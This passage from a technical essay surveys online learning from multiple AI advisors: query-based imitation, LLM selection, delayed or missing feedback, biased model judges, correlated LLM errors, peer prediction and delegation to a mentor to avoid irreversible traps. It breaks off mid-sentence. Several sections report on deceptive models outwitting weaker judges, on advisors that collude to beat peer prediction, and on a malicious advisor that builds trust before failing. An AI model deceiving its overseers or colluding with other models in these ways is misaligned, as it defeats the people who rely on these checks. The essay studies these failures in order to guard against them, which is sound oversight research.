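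### Imitating a person safely

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda formalize the idea of acting only on agreement in their work on online imitation learning. Their agent learns to act as a particular person would, and when it queries that person, the person chooses the action. The advisors are models of the person, and each assigns a probability to every possible action. The agent starts with a prior probability for each model and updates it by Bayes' rule whenever the person acts.

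In each round the agent trusts only the most probable models and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one trusted model assigns a 70% probability to the person going left and 30% to the person going right, and another assigns 40% and 60%. The agent goes left with probability 40%, goes right with probability 30%, and asks the person in the remaining 30% of cases. As it sees more of the person's choices, the trusted models' predictions converge and it asks less often.

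The number of queries is easy to bound if the person and the models never randomise. Let the agent trust every model with a current probability of at least $\alpha$, and let the true model start with probability $w$. Every query refutes at least one trusted model and so removes at least $\alpha$ of the total probability. The true model's share of what is left grows each time by a factor of at least $1/(1-\alpha)$, and it cannot exceed 1. There are therefore at most

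$$\frac{\ln(1/w)}{\alpha}$$

queries, even with infinitely many models. If $w$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.001, the limit is about 6,900. The true model is never refuted, so it stays trusted as long as $\alpha$ is no larger than $w$.

When the person does randomise, an unlucky run of choices can make the true model look unlikely. A standard property of Bayesian updating limits this risk. The reciprocal of the true model's probability doesn't rise on average, so the chance that the probability ever falls from $w$ to $\alpha$ is at most $\alpha/w$. With $w = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.00001$, that is 1%. A smaller $\alpha$ is safer, but more models then have to agree and the agent asks more often.

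As long as the agent trusts the true model, it never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the person would. This matters most when one bad action cannot be undone. Accidents can still be more likely than with the person in charge, because the person may also take the action when asked. If the agent asks with probability $\theta$ in a round, the total probability of any action is at most $1+\theta$ times the person's. Over a whole run, the probability of an accident rises by at most a factor of $e^q$, where $q$ is the largest possible sum of the values of $\theta$. If $q$ is 5, an accident that would happen in one run in a million with the person acting throughout could happen in at most about 148 runs in a million.

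### When the advisors agree on the wrong answer

Both schemes are safe only while the trusted predictors include a good one. If a good predictor was never in the pool, or is no longer trusted, the others can agree on a wrong answer. The agent then doesn't ask, so the mistake doesn't affect any predictor's score. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's guarantee assumes that a true model of the person has a positive prior probability, which is a strong assumption about a human being. It is an equally strong assumption that one of several AI systems trained on much the same text is a good predictor.

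Regret doesn't reveal mistakes that all the advisors share, but random checks of their unanimous answers can. If the advisors were wrong on at least 3% of these answers, 100 random checks would have a more than 95% chance of finding at least one error. I would be reluctant to rely on consensus without such checks, even though they don't improve the regret bound.

### Asking before acting

So far, advisors have been checked only after the agent acted, except where it handed the decision to a person. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, Russo, Celli and colleagues study queries that reveal the best action in a round before the agent acts. Their example is a platform that moderates posts automatically and can send a limited number to human reviewers, who they assume are always right.

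The algorithm again makes its $k$ queries in randomly chosen rounds and runs Hedge in the others. If the agent also learns all the losses after every round, its regret is at most $T\ln N/k$. For ten advisors and 10,000 rounds, this bound falls below Hedge's bound of 107 at about 215 queries. It is 46 with 500 queries and 12 with 2,000.

The proof is short. Let $L^*$ be the best advisor's total loss, $L^{\min}$ the total of the lowest losses in each round (0.5 in the bakery table), and $L$ Hedge's expected loss without queries. Russo and colleagues first show that

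$$(1-\eta)L \;\le\; L^* + \frac{\ln N}{\eta} - \eta L^{\min}.$$

With queries in a random fraction $k/T$ of the rounds, the expected loss becomes $(1-k/T)L + (k/T)L^{\min}$. If the agent sets its learning rate $\eta$ to $k/T$, the two terms with $L^{\min}$ cancel, which leaves $L^* + T\ln N/k$. The queries offset the extra loss from overreacting at a faster learning rate.

Russo and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the rate. Their proof uses a hard case in which two advisors' losses are nearly always equal. A random query then seldom saves anything, and the agent seldom sees a round that could show which advisor is better.

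If the agent learns the losses only in the rounds it queries, their bound is the smaller of $2T\sqrt{2\ln N/k}$ and $2T^2\ln N/k^2$. With 2,000 queries, the bound is 115, about half the bound for random checks after acting. With 500 or fewer queries, the bound for random checks is smaller, and it still applies because asking before acting rather than after cannot raise the agent's loss.

| When the agent asks | What it sees in other rounds | 100 queries | 500 | 2,000 |
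|---|---|---|---|---|
| After acting | Nothing | 1,073 | 480 | 240 |
| Before acting | Nothing | 1,073 | 480 | 115 |
| Before acting | All losses | 107 | 46 | 12 |

*Best available bounds on expected regret for ten advisors and 10,000 rounds.*

### Online LLM Picker

*Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) applies selective checking to language models. Its system, Online LLM Picker, collects an answer from every candidate model for each prompt in a stream, but can obtain a reference answer for only a few prompts. A model's loss is 1 minus the similarity between its answer and the reference, measured by shared wording or by closeness in meaning.

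The system weights the models as Hedge does, with a learning rate that depends on how much their losses vary. To decide whether to check a prompt, it treats each model's answer in turn as the reference and computes the variance of the losses under the current weights. It then multiplies the largest variance by the entropy of the weights, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 when all models have equal weight and 0 when one model has all of it.

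If two models have equal weights and their answers have a similarity of 0.4, the variance is 0.09 and the entropy is 1, so the formula gives a 9% chance of a check. Once one model has 90% of the weight, the same disagreement gives only a 1.5% chance. A minimum that falls over time keeps the chance from becoming too small. Because the chance now differs between prompts, dividing each loss by it is no longer equivalent to changing the learning rate. Without the division, prompts that cause disagreement would count too much.

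If all the models give the same answer, the system never checks it. This does not harm the choice between models, but it leaves their shared mistakes undiscovered.

Turrin and colleagues tested the system on ten datasets, including arithmetic, grammar correction, medical calculations and finance questions, with over 130 models in total. They compared it with random checking and several other rules, all adjusted to use the same number of checks on average. Regret was up to 2.51 times lower than with the best of the other rules, and finding the best model took up to 71.67% fewer reference answers.

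Those are the best cases. When the goal was to find a model within 0.1% of the best one's score, the median saving was 29%. Savings ranged from 0.67% for grammar correction to 70.69% for SQuAD v2, a set of questions some of which have no answer. When a model within 2.5% was good enough, the system saved nothing on three datasets and needed 20% more reference answers on the original SQuAD.

Turrin and colleagues don't claim a regret bound. Their system also follows the model with the highest weight instead of drawing one at random, so it loses Hedge's protection against the worst case. That is reasonable for their experiments, where they drew prompts at random from a fixed dataset, but the results are little evidence of how the system would perform on a changing stream of prompts.

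### BaRe-Mem

An agent that can answer questions itself also has to decide whether to take advice at all. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) describes a memory that helps a language model do this. For each question, the memory estimates how likely each advisor's answer, and the model's own, is to be right. It makes these estimates with a Bayesian linear regression on past verified answers. The regression's inputs are the advisor's identity and the model's internal representations of the question and the answer, so the estimates for one advisor can be high in science and low in logic.

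The model pays less attention to the answers of less reliable advisors. It consults them only if it expects to do better that way than alone. Let $\kappa$ be its estimated accuracy alone, $\rho$ its accuracy with trustworthy advice, and $\delta$ the accuracy it loses through bad advice. Consulting is worthwhile if the reliability of the most reliable advisor is at least

$$\frac{\delta}{\rho+\delta-\kappa},$$

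provided that $\delta$ is positive and $\rho$ exceeds $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.7$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.5. If the model becomes better on its own, with $\kappa = 0.8$, the threshold rises to 0.67.

Feng and colleagues tested this on nine benchmarks with six advisors, replacing a growing share of the advisors' answers with fluent but wrong ones. The table gives the results for one central model, Qwen3-14B, on the six benchmarks where the models' abilities differed most.

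| Share of answers replaced | 0% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| Model with all advice, no memory | 69.8 | 60.4 | 50.6 |
| BaRe-Mem | 76.1 | 71.6 | 68.6 |
| Questions on which BaRe-Mem consulted | 90 | 76 | 21 |

*Accuracy and consultation rate in per cent.*

Feng and colleagues varied the share of verified outcomes they wrote to the memory. Accuracy was already clearly higher with less than 1% of them, about 170 questions, and most of the gain came well before they had supplied every outcome.

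The paper proves that the memory computes its regression exactly, and that choosing between following advice and answering independently is at least as accurate as the better of the two fixed policies, minus a penalty for wrong choices. It doesn't bound how often the choice is wrong, so the result is not a regret guarantee. The wrong answers in the experiment also came at a steady rate, whereas a malicious advisor could behave well until it had earned a good record.

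That would be a problem because, as another of their proofs shows, the memory's estimates don't depend on the order in which verified answers arrive, so old results count as much as new ones. If an advisor has been right on 1,000 verified questions of the same kind and then starts to fail, it takes 1,000 verified failures to bring its estimated reliability back to one half. Hedge was equally slow to abandon an advisor that had started to fail, but it received a loss in every round. If BaRe-Mem receives one verified answer in a hundred, those 1,000 failures take 100,000 questions.

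## When outcomes come late, never, or from a judge who can be fooled

Every regret guarantee so far relies on the agent learning some true outcomes. Suppose it never learns any and sees only the recommendations of two advisors who always disagree. In one possible world advisor A is right in every round, and in another B is.

The agent receives the same information in both worlds, so it follows A with the same probabilities in both. Let $q$ be the expected number of rounds, out of $T$, in which it follows A. Its expected loss is $T-q$ if A is right and $q$ if B is right. These add up to $T$, so at least one is $T/2$ or more. The advisor who is right has no loss, so the agent's regret equals its expected loss, which is at least $T/2$ in at least one of the two worlds.

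Unlike the rain-and-dry argument, this one also covers agents that randomise. Tossing a coin every day gives an expected regret of exactly $T/2$, and no amount of computing power can improve that guarantee. An agent that starts 90% confident in A will do better if A is right, but it will never find out whether its confidence was justified.

### What the feedback has to reveal

Partial monitoring is the study of the many cases between full feedback and none. The agent knows what loss and what signal each action would produce under each outcome, but it sees only the signal. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) illustrates this with a spam filter that can also ask the user, which incurs a loss of $c$.

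| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if not spam | What the filter learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark as spam | 0 | 1 | Nothing |
| Let through | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Ask | $c$ | $c$ | The right answer |

Without the third action, the spam filter problem is the two-worlds problem. Adding that action makes the lowest worst-case regret depend on $c$. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that every problem with finitely many actions and outcomes belongs to one of four classes, and the spam filter problem can be in any of them, depending on $c$.

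| Class | Growth of regret | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | Asking is free |
| Easy | $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms | $c$ is above 0 and at most 1/2 |
| Hard | $T^{2/3}$ | $c$ is above 1/2 |
| Hopeless | $T$ | Asking is impossible |

The proof completed a classification that had taken 17 years. According to *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012), Piccolboni and Schindelhauer showed in 2001 that regret either grows in proportion to $T$ or can be kept to order $T^{3/4}$, and later work lowered this bound to $T^{2/3}$.

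The class depends on whether the agent can estimate the difference in loss between neighbouring actions, and on which actions it must take to do so. Roughly, two actions are neighbours if some mix of outcomes makes both of them best. If asking has a loss of 0.3, it is the best action whenever between 30% and 70% of messages are spam. It is then a neighbour of both other actions, so when it is unclear which action is best, the filter can get the information it needs from an action that is close to optimal. If asking has a loss of 0.7, it is never the best action, but the filter must still ask sometimes. Each time, its loss is at least 0.2 higher than the average loss of the better of the other two actions.

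This extra loss produces the power of 2/3. In the previous section, each check added 1 to the agent's total, and the minimum total over 10,000 rounds was 920. With a thousand times as many rounds, that minimum would grow 100-fold, whereas $\sqrt{T}$ would grow only about 32-fold.

Here, an agent can estimate the difference in loss between two actions if it can assign a number to every pair of an action and a signal so that, for each outcome, the numbers for the signals that all the actions would produce add up to that difference. For the spam filter, the loss from marking a message is 1 lower than the loss from letting it through if the message is spam, and 1 higher if it isn't. The agent can assign −1 to the answer "spam", +1 to the answer "not spam", and 0 to everything else. In the two-worlds problem, each action produces the same signal under both outcomes, so the sum is also the same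 and cannot equal −1 for one outcome and +1 for the other.

The agent needs to know only the difference between the advisers' losses, not the losses themselves. A taxpayer can compare two advisers after learning only that one's tax return would have saved £200 more than the other's.

### Outcomes that come late

A fixed delay slows learning down but doesn't prevent it. Suppose each outcome arrives in time for the decision $d$ rounds later. The agent can run $d$ separate copies of Hedge and use them in rotation, so that each copy knows the outcome of its last decision before it makes the next. Each copy plays $T/d$ rounds with a regret of at most $\sqrt{(T/2d)\ln N}$, and the $d$ copies together have at most

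$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,T}{2}\ln N}.$$

For ten advisors, 10,000 rounds and a delay of 100, this bound is 1,073, ten times the bound without delay. Some increase is unavoidable. Suppose a separate coin toss sets each advisor's loss for 100 rounds at a time. The agent learns nothing about a toss until those 100 rounds are over, and its expected regret is about 770.

The bank from the first section waits ten years to learn whether a loan was good. If it makes one such loan a month and has three advisors, it needs about 2,200 years to bring its bound down to 0.05 per loan, compared with 18 years if there were no delay.

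When delays keep growing, average regret may never vanish. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) is motivated by the problem of predicting the results of computations too large to run, where an agent learns from small computations while predicting much larger ones. Its counterexample uses fair coins. The agent forecasts the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times, and so on, and learns how each coin landed only after making all its forecasts for that coin. A forecast that gives heads a probability of $p$ has a loss of $(1-p)^2$ if the coin landed heads and $p^2$ if it landed tails.

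The best forecast is always one half, which loses 0.25 per round. Two of the advisors are "gamblers", one always certain of heads and the other of tails. The latest coin accounts for more than nine tenths of the rounds so far. If it lands heads, the heads gambler has lost nothing in those rounds and at most 1 in each earlier round, so its average loss is below 0.1 and the agent's average regret is above 0.15. If the coin lands tails, the same argument applies to the tails gambler.

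If an agent departs from one half, the same arithmetic gives an average regret of more than 0.125 whenever it leans the wrong way on a coin, and with fair coins it will do so infinitely often. This happens because eleven million rounds contain only eight tosses, so luck never averages out. Giving later rounds less weight would help with these coins, but Garrabrant and colleagues note that any particular choice of weights would fail in some environment with still longer repetitions.

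Their algorithm, EvOp, compares advisors in pairs instead of using total regret. For each pair, it takes a round in which their forecasts differ noticeably, waits for the outcome, and only then takes another such round, so each coin counts at most once. On these rounds, a gambler loses 0 or 1 per coin, one half on average, while the advisor who says one half loses 0.25, so the gambler falls steadily further behind. EvOp scores each advisor by its worst comparison with any rival and copies the advisor with the best score.

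Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if some advisor gives the correct probabilities on a sequence of questions, and the outcomes all arrive eventually, EvOp's forecasts on those questions converge to that advisor's. EvOp doesn't need to know which questions the advisor is good at. But the theorem gives no guarantee when the best advisor is good but not exactly correct, which is the usual case in practice. Convergence can also be extremely slow. If each delay is ten times the last, thirty comparisons between two advisors would take about $10^{29}$ rounds.

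### An open problem in logical uncertainty

Garrabrant also posed a simpler version of the delay problem with logical uncertainty in mind. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts a reasoner could work out in principle but lacks the time to compute, such as a very distant digit of π. In this version, one advisor gives every bit in a sequence a 1/3 probability of being 1, and the other gives 2/3. Before the agent forecasts bit $n$, it has seen only about the first $\log n$ bits. The agent fails if the probability it assigned to the actual sequence becomes vanishingly small compared with the probability one of the advisors assigned.

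Garrabrant conjectured that every agent fails on some sequence, but he reports in *another concise open problem* that Janos Kramer disproved this. Kramer's agent copies one of two advisors for long stretches. When it has fallen behind that advisor, it moves its forecasts slightly towards the second advisor's. If this makes the forecasts more accurate, the agent recovers some of its deficit. If it doesn't, the second advisor has done so badly that the agent is now ahead of it. But the method relies on the advisors never changing their forecasts. Kramer also sketched an argument that every agent fails against two advisors whose forecasts slowly approach one half from either side.

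In Garrabrant's next problem, the advisors are all programs that compute a probability for each bit within a polynomial time limit. One program defeats another on a sequence if, as more bits arrive, the probability the loser assigned to the bits so far becomes vanishingly small compared with the winner's. Garrabrant asks whether an agent that names a program after each bit can eventually name only undefeated programs, on every sequence where an undefeated program exists. The agent has no time limit.

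### A judge with a bias

The only feedback many users of AI systems get is a verdict from a person or another AI system, and that verdict can be wrong.

Suppose advisor A is right 80% of the time and the judge marks 80% of its answers as right. Advisor B is right only 60% of the time but more persuasive, and the judge marks 90% of its answers as right. Even if the judge accepts every correct answer from B, it must also accept three quarters of B's wrong ones.

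An agent that runs Hedge on these verdicts will learn to follow B. With the learning rate set for 10,000 rounds, it follows B with a probability of about 91% after 1,000 rounds, and that probability keeps rising. Its regret on the judged losses is at most 59 over the whole run, so the agent appears to be doing very well on the only record it has. But its true loss approaches 0.4 per round, while A's is 0.2, so its true regret approaches 0.2 per round.

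To bound the damage, write $\tilde\ell_t(i)$ for the judged loss of advisor $i$ and $b_t(i) = \ell_t(i) - \tilde\ell_t(i)$ for the judge's leniency towards it. The agent's true regret towards advisor $i$ is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\tilde\ell_t(i_t) - \tilde\ell_t(i)\bigr) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(b_t(i_t) - b_t(i)\bigr).$$

Hedge bounds the first sum. If the judge's expected leniency towards any two advisors never differs by more than $\beta$ in a round, the second sum is at most $\beta T$ in expectation. The agent's expected true regret is therefore at most

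$$\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln N} + \beta T.$$

In the example, the judge's leniency is 0 towards A and 0.3 towards B, so the bound approaches 0.3 per round. The actual regret is 0.2 because B's judged loss is 0.1 lower than A's, which makes the first sum negative. The bound cannot be improved in general. If B were right 50.1% of the time and the judge passed 80.1% of its answers, the agent would still eventually choose B, and its regret would approach 0.299.

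The judge's leniency matters only if it differs between advisors, as with the imperfectly observed losses in the section on discounting the future. If the judge instead gets 10% of its verdicts wrong at random, regardless of which advisor answered, the measured differences between advisors shrink to 80% of their true size, and the agent's regret bound rises only from 59 to 74.

Language models used as judges are more lenient toward some models than others. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers to mark those of others. Each judge gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company, and too little to more accurate ones. This happens because this kind of judge rewards agreement with its own answers. A perfect copy of a judge that is right 70% of the time would score 100%, while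 an advisor that is always right would score 70%.

Stronger model judges are still biased, though less so, according to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026). The advisors may also be stronger than the judge. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) reports that model judges did worse than random guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size.

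A small number of true outcomes can reveal such a bias. In the example, A would score about 20 points higher than B on 100 questions with known answers, with a standard error of about 6 points. That gap is large enough to show that the judge has ranked them in the wrong order.

### Accuracy from agreement alone

If nobody can judge the advisors' answers, the answers still contain some information about accuracy, because accurate advisors tend to agree with each other. Suppose three advisors answer the same yes-or-no questions with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and make independent errors. Two advisors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the first two agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the questions. The first and third agree on 58%, and the second and third on 56%.

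An agent that sees only these three percentages can recover the accuracies. If $a_i$ is the accuracy of advisor $i$ and $g_{ij}$ the rate at which $i$ and $j$ agree, then

$$2g_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1).$$

The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two that involve the first advisor and dividing by the third gives

$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.16}{0.12} = 0.64,$$

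so $2a_1 - 1 = 0.8$ and $a_1 = 0.9$. The other two follow as 0.8 and 0.6.

The square root could also be −0.8, which gives accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Three advisors with these accuracies agree exactly as often as the original three. This is the two-worlds problem again, and the agent can tell the two cases apart only by making an assumption, such as that most advisors do better than chance. The estimates also need a fair amount of data, since even with 1,000 questions the estimate of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.05.

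Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, extend this idea to any number of advisors, and to questions where "yes" and "no" are not equally common. They rank the advisors using the main pattern in how their answers vary together. An older method, by Dawid and Skene, first treats the majority's answers as correct and uses them to estimate each advisor's accuracy. It then weights the votes by those accuracies to revise the answers, and repeats the process. Parisi and colleagues point out that this older method can settle on a poor solution if the majority's answers are a bad starting point.

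All this depends on the advisors' errors being independent. If their accuracies stay at 90%, 80% and 60%, but the third advisor is wrong whenever the second is, those two agree on 80% of the questions instead of 56%. The same calculation then estimates accuracies of 68% for the best advisor, an impossible 117% for the middle one and 72% for the worst.

When the calculation produces an impossible number, we can at least tell that it has failed, but it can also fail without producing one. If the second and third advisors are identical copies, each right 60% of the time, the calculation estimates that both copies are right 100% of the time and the good advisor 58%.

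With more advisors, shared errors show up in the data. Parisi and colleagues prove that if some advisors form a cartel, all aiming at the same false answers, the table contains two patterns instead of one. Their method tolerates a small cartel without knowing who belongs to it. It cannot tolerate cartels of every size, because we can't tell from the answers which group is aiming at the truth. If "yes" and "no" are equally common in both the true answers and the cartel's target answers, swapping the two groups' roles produces the same data.

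### How far language models share their mistakes

Fairly clear evidence shows that language models' errors are not independent. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

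This is still true of recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked panels of models which of two responses was better and compared the verdicts with known answers. They convert the average correlation $\rho$ between the errors of $n$ judges into an effective number of independent judges,

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority |
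|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six frontier models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

*Results on 400 pairs of responses. The ten open-weight judges are five models with two prompts each.*

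The three frontier models from different companies erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Such shared errors would badly mislead an agent that estimates accuracy from agreement. If three advisors are each right 92% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, they agree so often that the formula above estimates their accuracy at about 97%. The agent would then underestimate their error rate by more than half.

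The effective number measures how much independent evidence a panel provides, not how often its majority is right. The mixed panel had the highest effective number, but the majority vote of the three frontier models from different companies was more accurate. On a second set of 300 pairs, where the frontier models were less accurate, the mixed panel's majority was the most accurate.

Adding more advisors does little when they share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that increasing the number of votes by the same small model from one to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

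A vote can do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3% accuracy for a majority vote of 15 models and 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Confidence may not help identify shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a few questions on which GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, though the sample of 46 questions was too small to show that this happened more often than it would by chance.

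Models sometimes make the same mistake simply because a question has a tempting wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by estimating from other models how attractive each wrong answer was. Among 38 models on ten benchmarks, pairs still shared more errors than expected. They also found a way to predict, without using any right answers, which pairs would share these excess errors. They compressed two models' responses to open-ended prompts, first together and then separately, and measured how much shorter the joint result was. Pairs whose responses had little structure in common shared about half as much excess error as the most similar pairs. An agent could use such a measure to choose more varied advisors, although the association was modest (rank correlation −0.22).

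### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction uses the relation between answers in a different way. Instead of estimating accuracy from how often advisors agree, it rewards an advisor if its answer helps to predict what another advisor will say. In Qiu and colleagues' version, a separate language model, the predictor, estimates the probability of advisor B's answer twice, before and after seeing A's. Advisor A's score is

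$$\ln P(\text{B's answer} \mid \text{A's answer}) - \ln P(\text{B's answer}).$$

A scores 0.69 if its answer raises the probability from 25% to 50%, and −0.69 if its answer lowers the probability from 25% to 12.5%. Every advisor takes a turn in each role. The idea is that someone who understands a question can often anticipate other people's mistakes, and someone who doesn't understand it can give a predictor little useful information.

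In theory, this rewards honesty. If all participants start from the same beliefs about how their answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no advisor can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium of this kind gives anyone a higher expected score. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version of this result for participants who start from different beliefs, provided there are enough participants.

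Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on about 37,000 questions in 85 subjects. After training an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, they trained it again to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. Unlike a judge, a predictor became better at separating honest from deceptive answers as the participants grew larger relative to it, including when they were over 100 times its size. Their explanation is that a weak predictor relies more on the answer it is shown, so a misleading answer does more damage to its prediction and gets a lower score.

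The method worked much better in some subjects than in others. Across models, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so an agent that chose advisors by score there would tend to pick the worse ones.

Collusion is another weakness, since the theorems cover only one advisor deviating at a time. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two or more participants were deceptive. With a much smaller predictor, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, but results were mixed with three.

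The method also does not correct honest mistakes that the advisors share. In Qiu and colleagues' theorem, an honest advisor is one that reports the answer it believes, whether or not that answer is right. If most advisors hold the same misconception, reporting it is a very good way to predict what the others will say.

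## When following bad advice once cannot be undone

With ten advisors and 10,000 rounds, Hedge guarantees an expected regret of at most 107. The bound does not restrict which rounds the extra losses fall in. Suppose a hospital takes AI advice on 10,000 prescriptions and counts every wrong dose as a loss of 1. The bound is the same whether the 107 extra mistakes all involve vitamins or one of them is a fatal dose of a heart drug.

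The hospital could instead measure each loss by the harm done, but a loss of 1 would then have to represent the worst possible harm, and the bound would grow with that harm. For example, an agent might make 10,000 financial decisions, of which 9,999 put £100 at risk and one puts £1 million at risk. If a loss of 1 represents £1 million, a regret of 107 is £107 million, although the agent cannot lose more than about £2 million in total.

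An agent that knows the stakes $c_t$ in advance can do better by running Hedge on losses weighted by the stakes. The proof for Hedge then bounds its regret by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t^2}.$$

If every decision puts £100 at risk, the regret bound is about £10,700. The single large decision raises the bound to £1.07 million, which is more than can be lost on that decision, and averaging cannot help because the decision happens only once.

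### Traps

A bad decision can also affect every later round. A trap is a state from which the agent cannot recover lost value. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example. An agent earns 1 per round as long as it takes action $a$, but if it ever takes action $b$, it earns 0 forever. In a second possible world, the effects of the two actions are swapped.

Suppose one advisor recommends $a$ and the other $b$, and the agent follows the first with probability $p$ in round 1. It enters the trap with probability $1-p$ in the first world and $p$ in the second. At least one of these probabilities is one half or more, so in at least one world the agent's expected regret over $T$ rounds, compared with following the better advisor from the start, is about $T/2$ or more. Unlike in the case of the historian's anonymous letter, where no evidence ever arrived, the agent learns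 after a single round which advisor was right, but it may already be in the trap and unable to use the information.

Algorithms that learn by trial and error are particularly vulnerable to mistakes that cannot be undone. With ten advisors, EXP3 follows each with probability 10% in its first round. An agent that tries an action with probability 0.1% per round will almost certainly try it within 10,000 rounds. Kosoy points out that learning algorithms with guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

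Ordinary regret doesn't measure the damage, because once the agent is in the trap, both advisors have a loss of 1 in every round and the agent accumulates no further regret relative to either. Reinforcement learning studies agents whose actions affect their later situation. Much of its theory avoids the problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the agent regularly starts afresh, but neither assumption suits surgery or spaceflight.

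### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy's solution lets the agent delegate any round to a trusted person, who chooses the action while the agent watches. Kosoy calls this person the advisor, but later papers use "mentor", which is clearer here because the agent's other advisors are not trusted.

The agent starts with $N$ hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the mentor's behaviour in it. The environment is a Markov decision process, meaning that the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each hypothesis implies a best action in every state, so it can serve as an advisor. The algorithm has three steps:

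1. At the start of every interval of $\tau$ rounds, draw a hypothesis according to the current probabilities.
2. In each round, find the best action under that hypothesis. If the mentor might take this action under every remaining hypothesis, take it. Otherwise, delegate.
3. After the round, update the probabilities by Bayes' rule and drop every hypothesis whose probability is below a threshold $\eta$.

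The second step assumes that the mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap, so any action the mentor might take is safe. The agent can learn that such an action is safe without trying it.

In the example with two worlds, suppose the agent draws the first world, where $a$ is the best action. The mentor would never take $a$ in the second world, so the agent delegates instead of acting alone with a 50% chance of disaster. If the mentor takes $a$, this rules out the second world, and the agent can act alone from then on.

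Kosoy makes two assumptions about the mentor, which have to hold in every state:

- The mentor takes only safe actions, meaning actions that don't reduce the value attainable in the long run.
- The mentor takes the best long-run action with a probability of more than some minimum $\epsilon$.

The mentor can otherwise be quite bad at the task. If there are ten actions and no traps, a mentor who picks at random meets both conditions for any $\epsilon$ below 0.1. The agent can learn to do much better than such a mentor, which it could not do by always delegating.

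The number of delegations is limited because the agent learns from each one. It delegates when at least one remaining hypothesis rules out the mentor taking the action the agent is considering, so the mentor's choice is evidence about which hypothesis is true. Kosoy proves that each delegation provides information of at least order $\eta\epsilon$. The agent's initial uncertainty is $\ln N$, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$.

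The future-discounted regret, averaged over the hypotheses, is at most a constant times

$$\eta N + \frac{\bar t}{\tau} + \sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\tau \ln N}{\eta}} + \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\tau\ln N}{\eta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}+A\right),$$

where $A$ is the number of actions and $\bar t$ measures how costly a mistake can be when it doesn't lead into a trap. The first term allows for the chance of dropping the true hypothesis. The second is the cost of changing plans between intervals, the third the cost of following wrong hypotheses while learning, and the last the cost of delegating.

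Lowering $\eta$ makes the agent less likely to drop the true hypothesis, but also makes it delegate more and learn more slowly. The best balance has $\eta$ shrink like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and $\tau$ grow like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1. All four terms are then at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$.

| Effective horizon | Regret, out of 1 | Delegations |
|---|---|---|
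| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 100 |

*Orders of magnitude in Kosoy's bounds, with all constants set to 1.*

The constants are not small, however. The regret in the table has to be multiplied by an unspecified number and by

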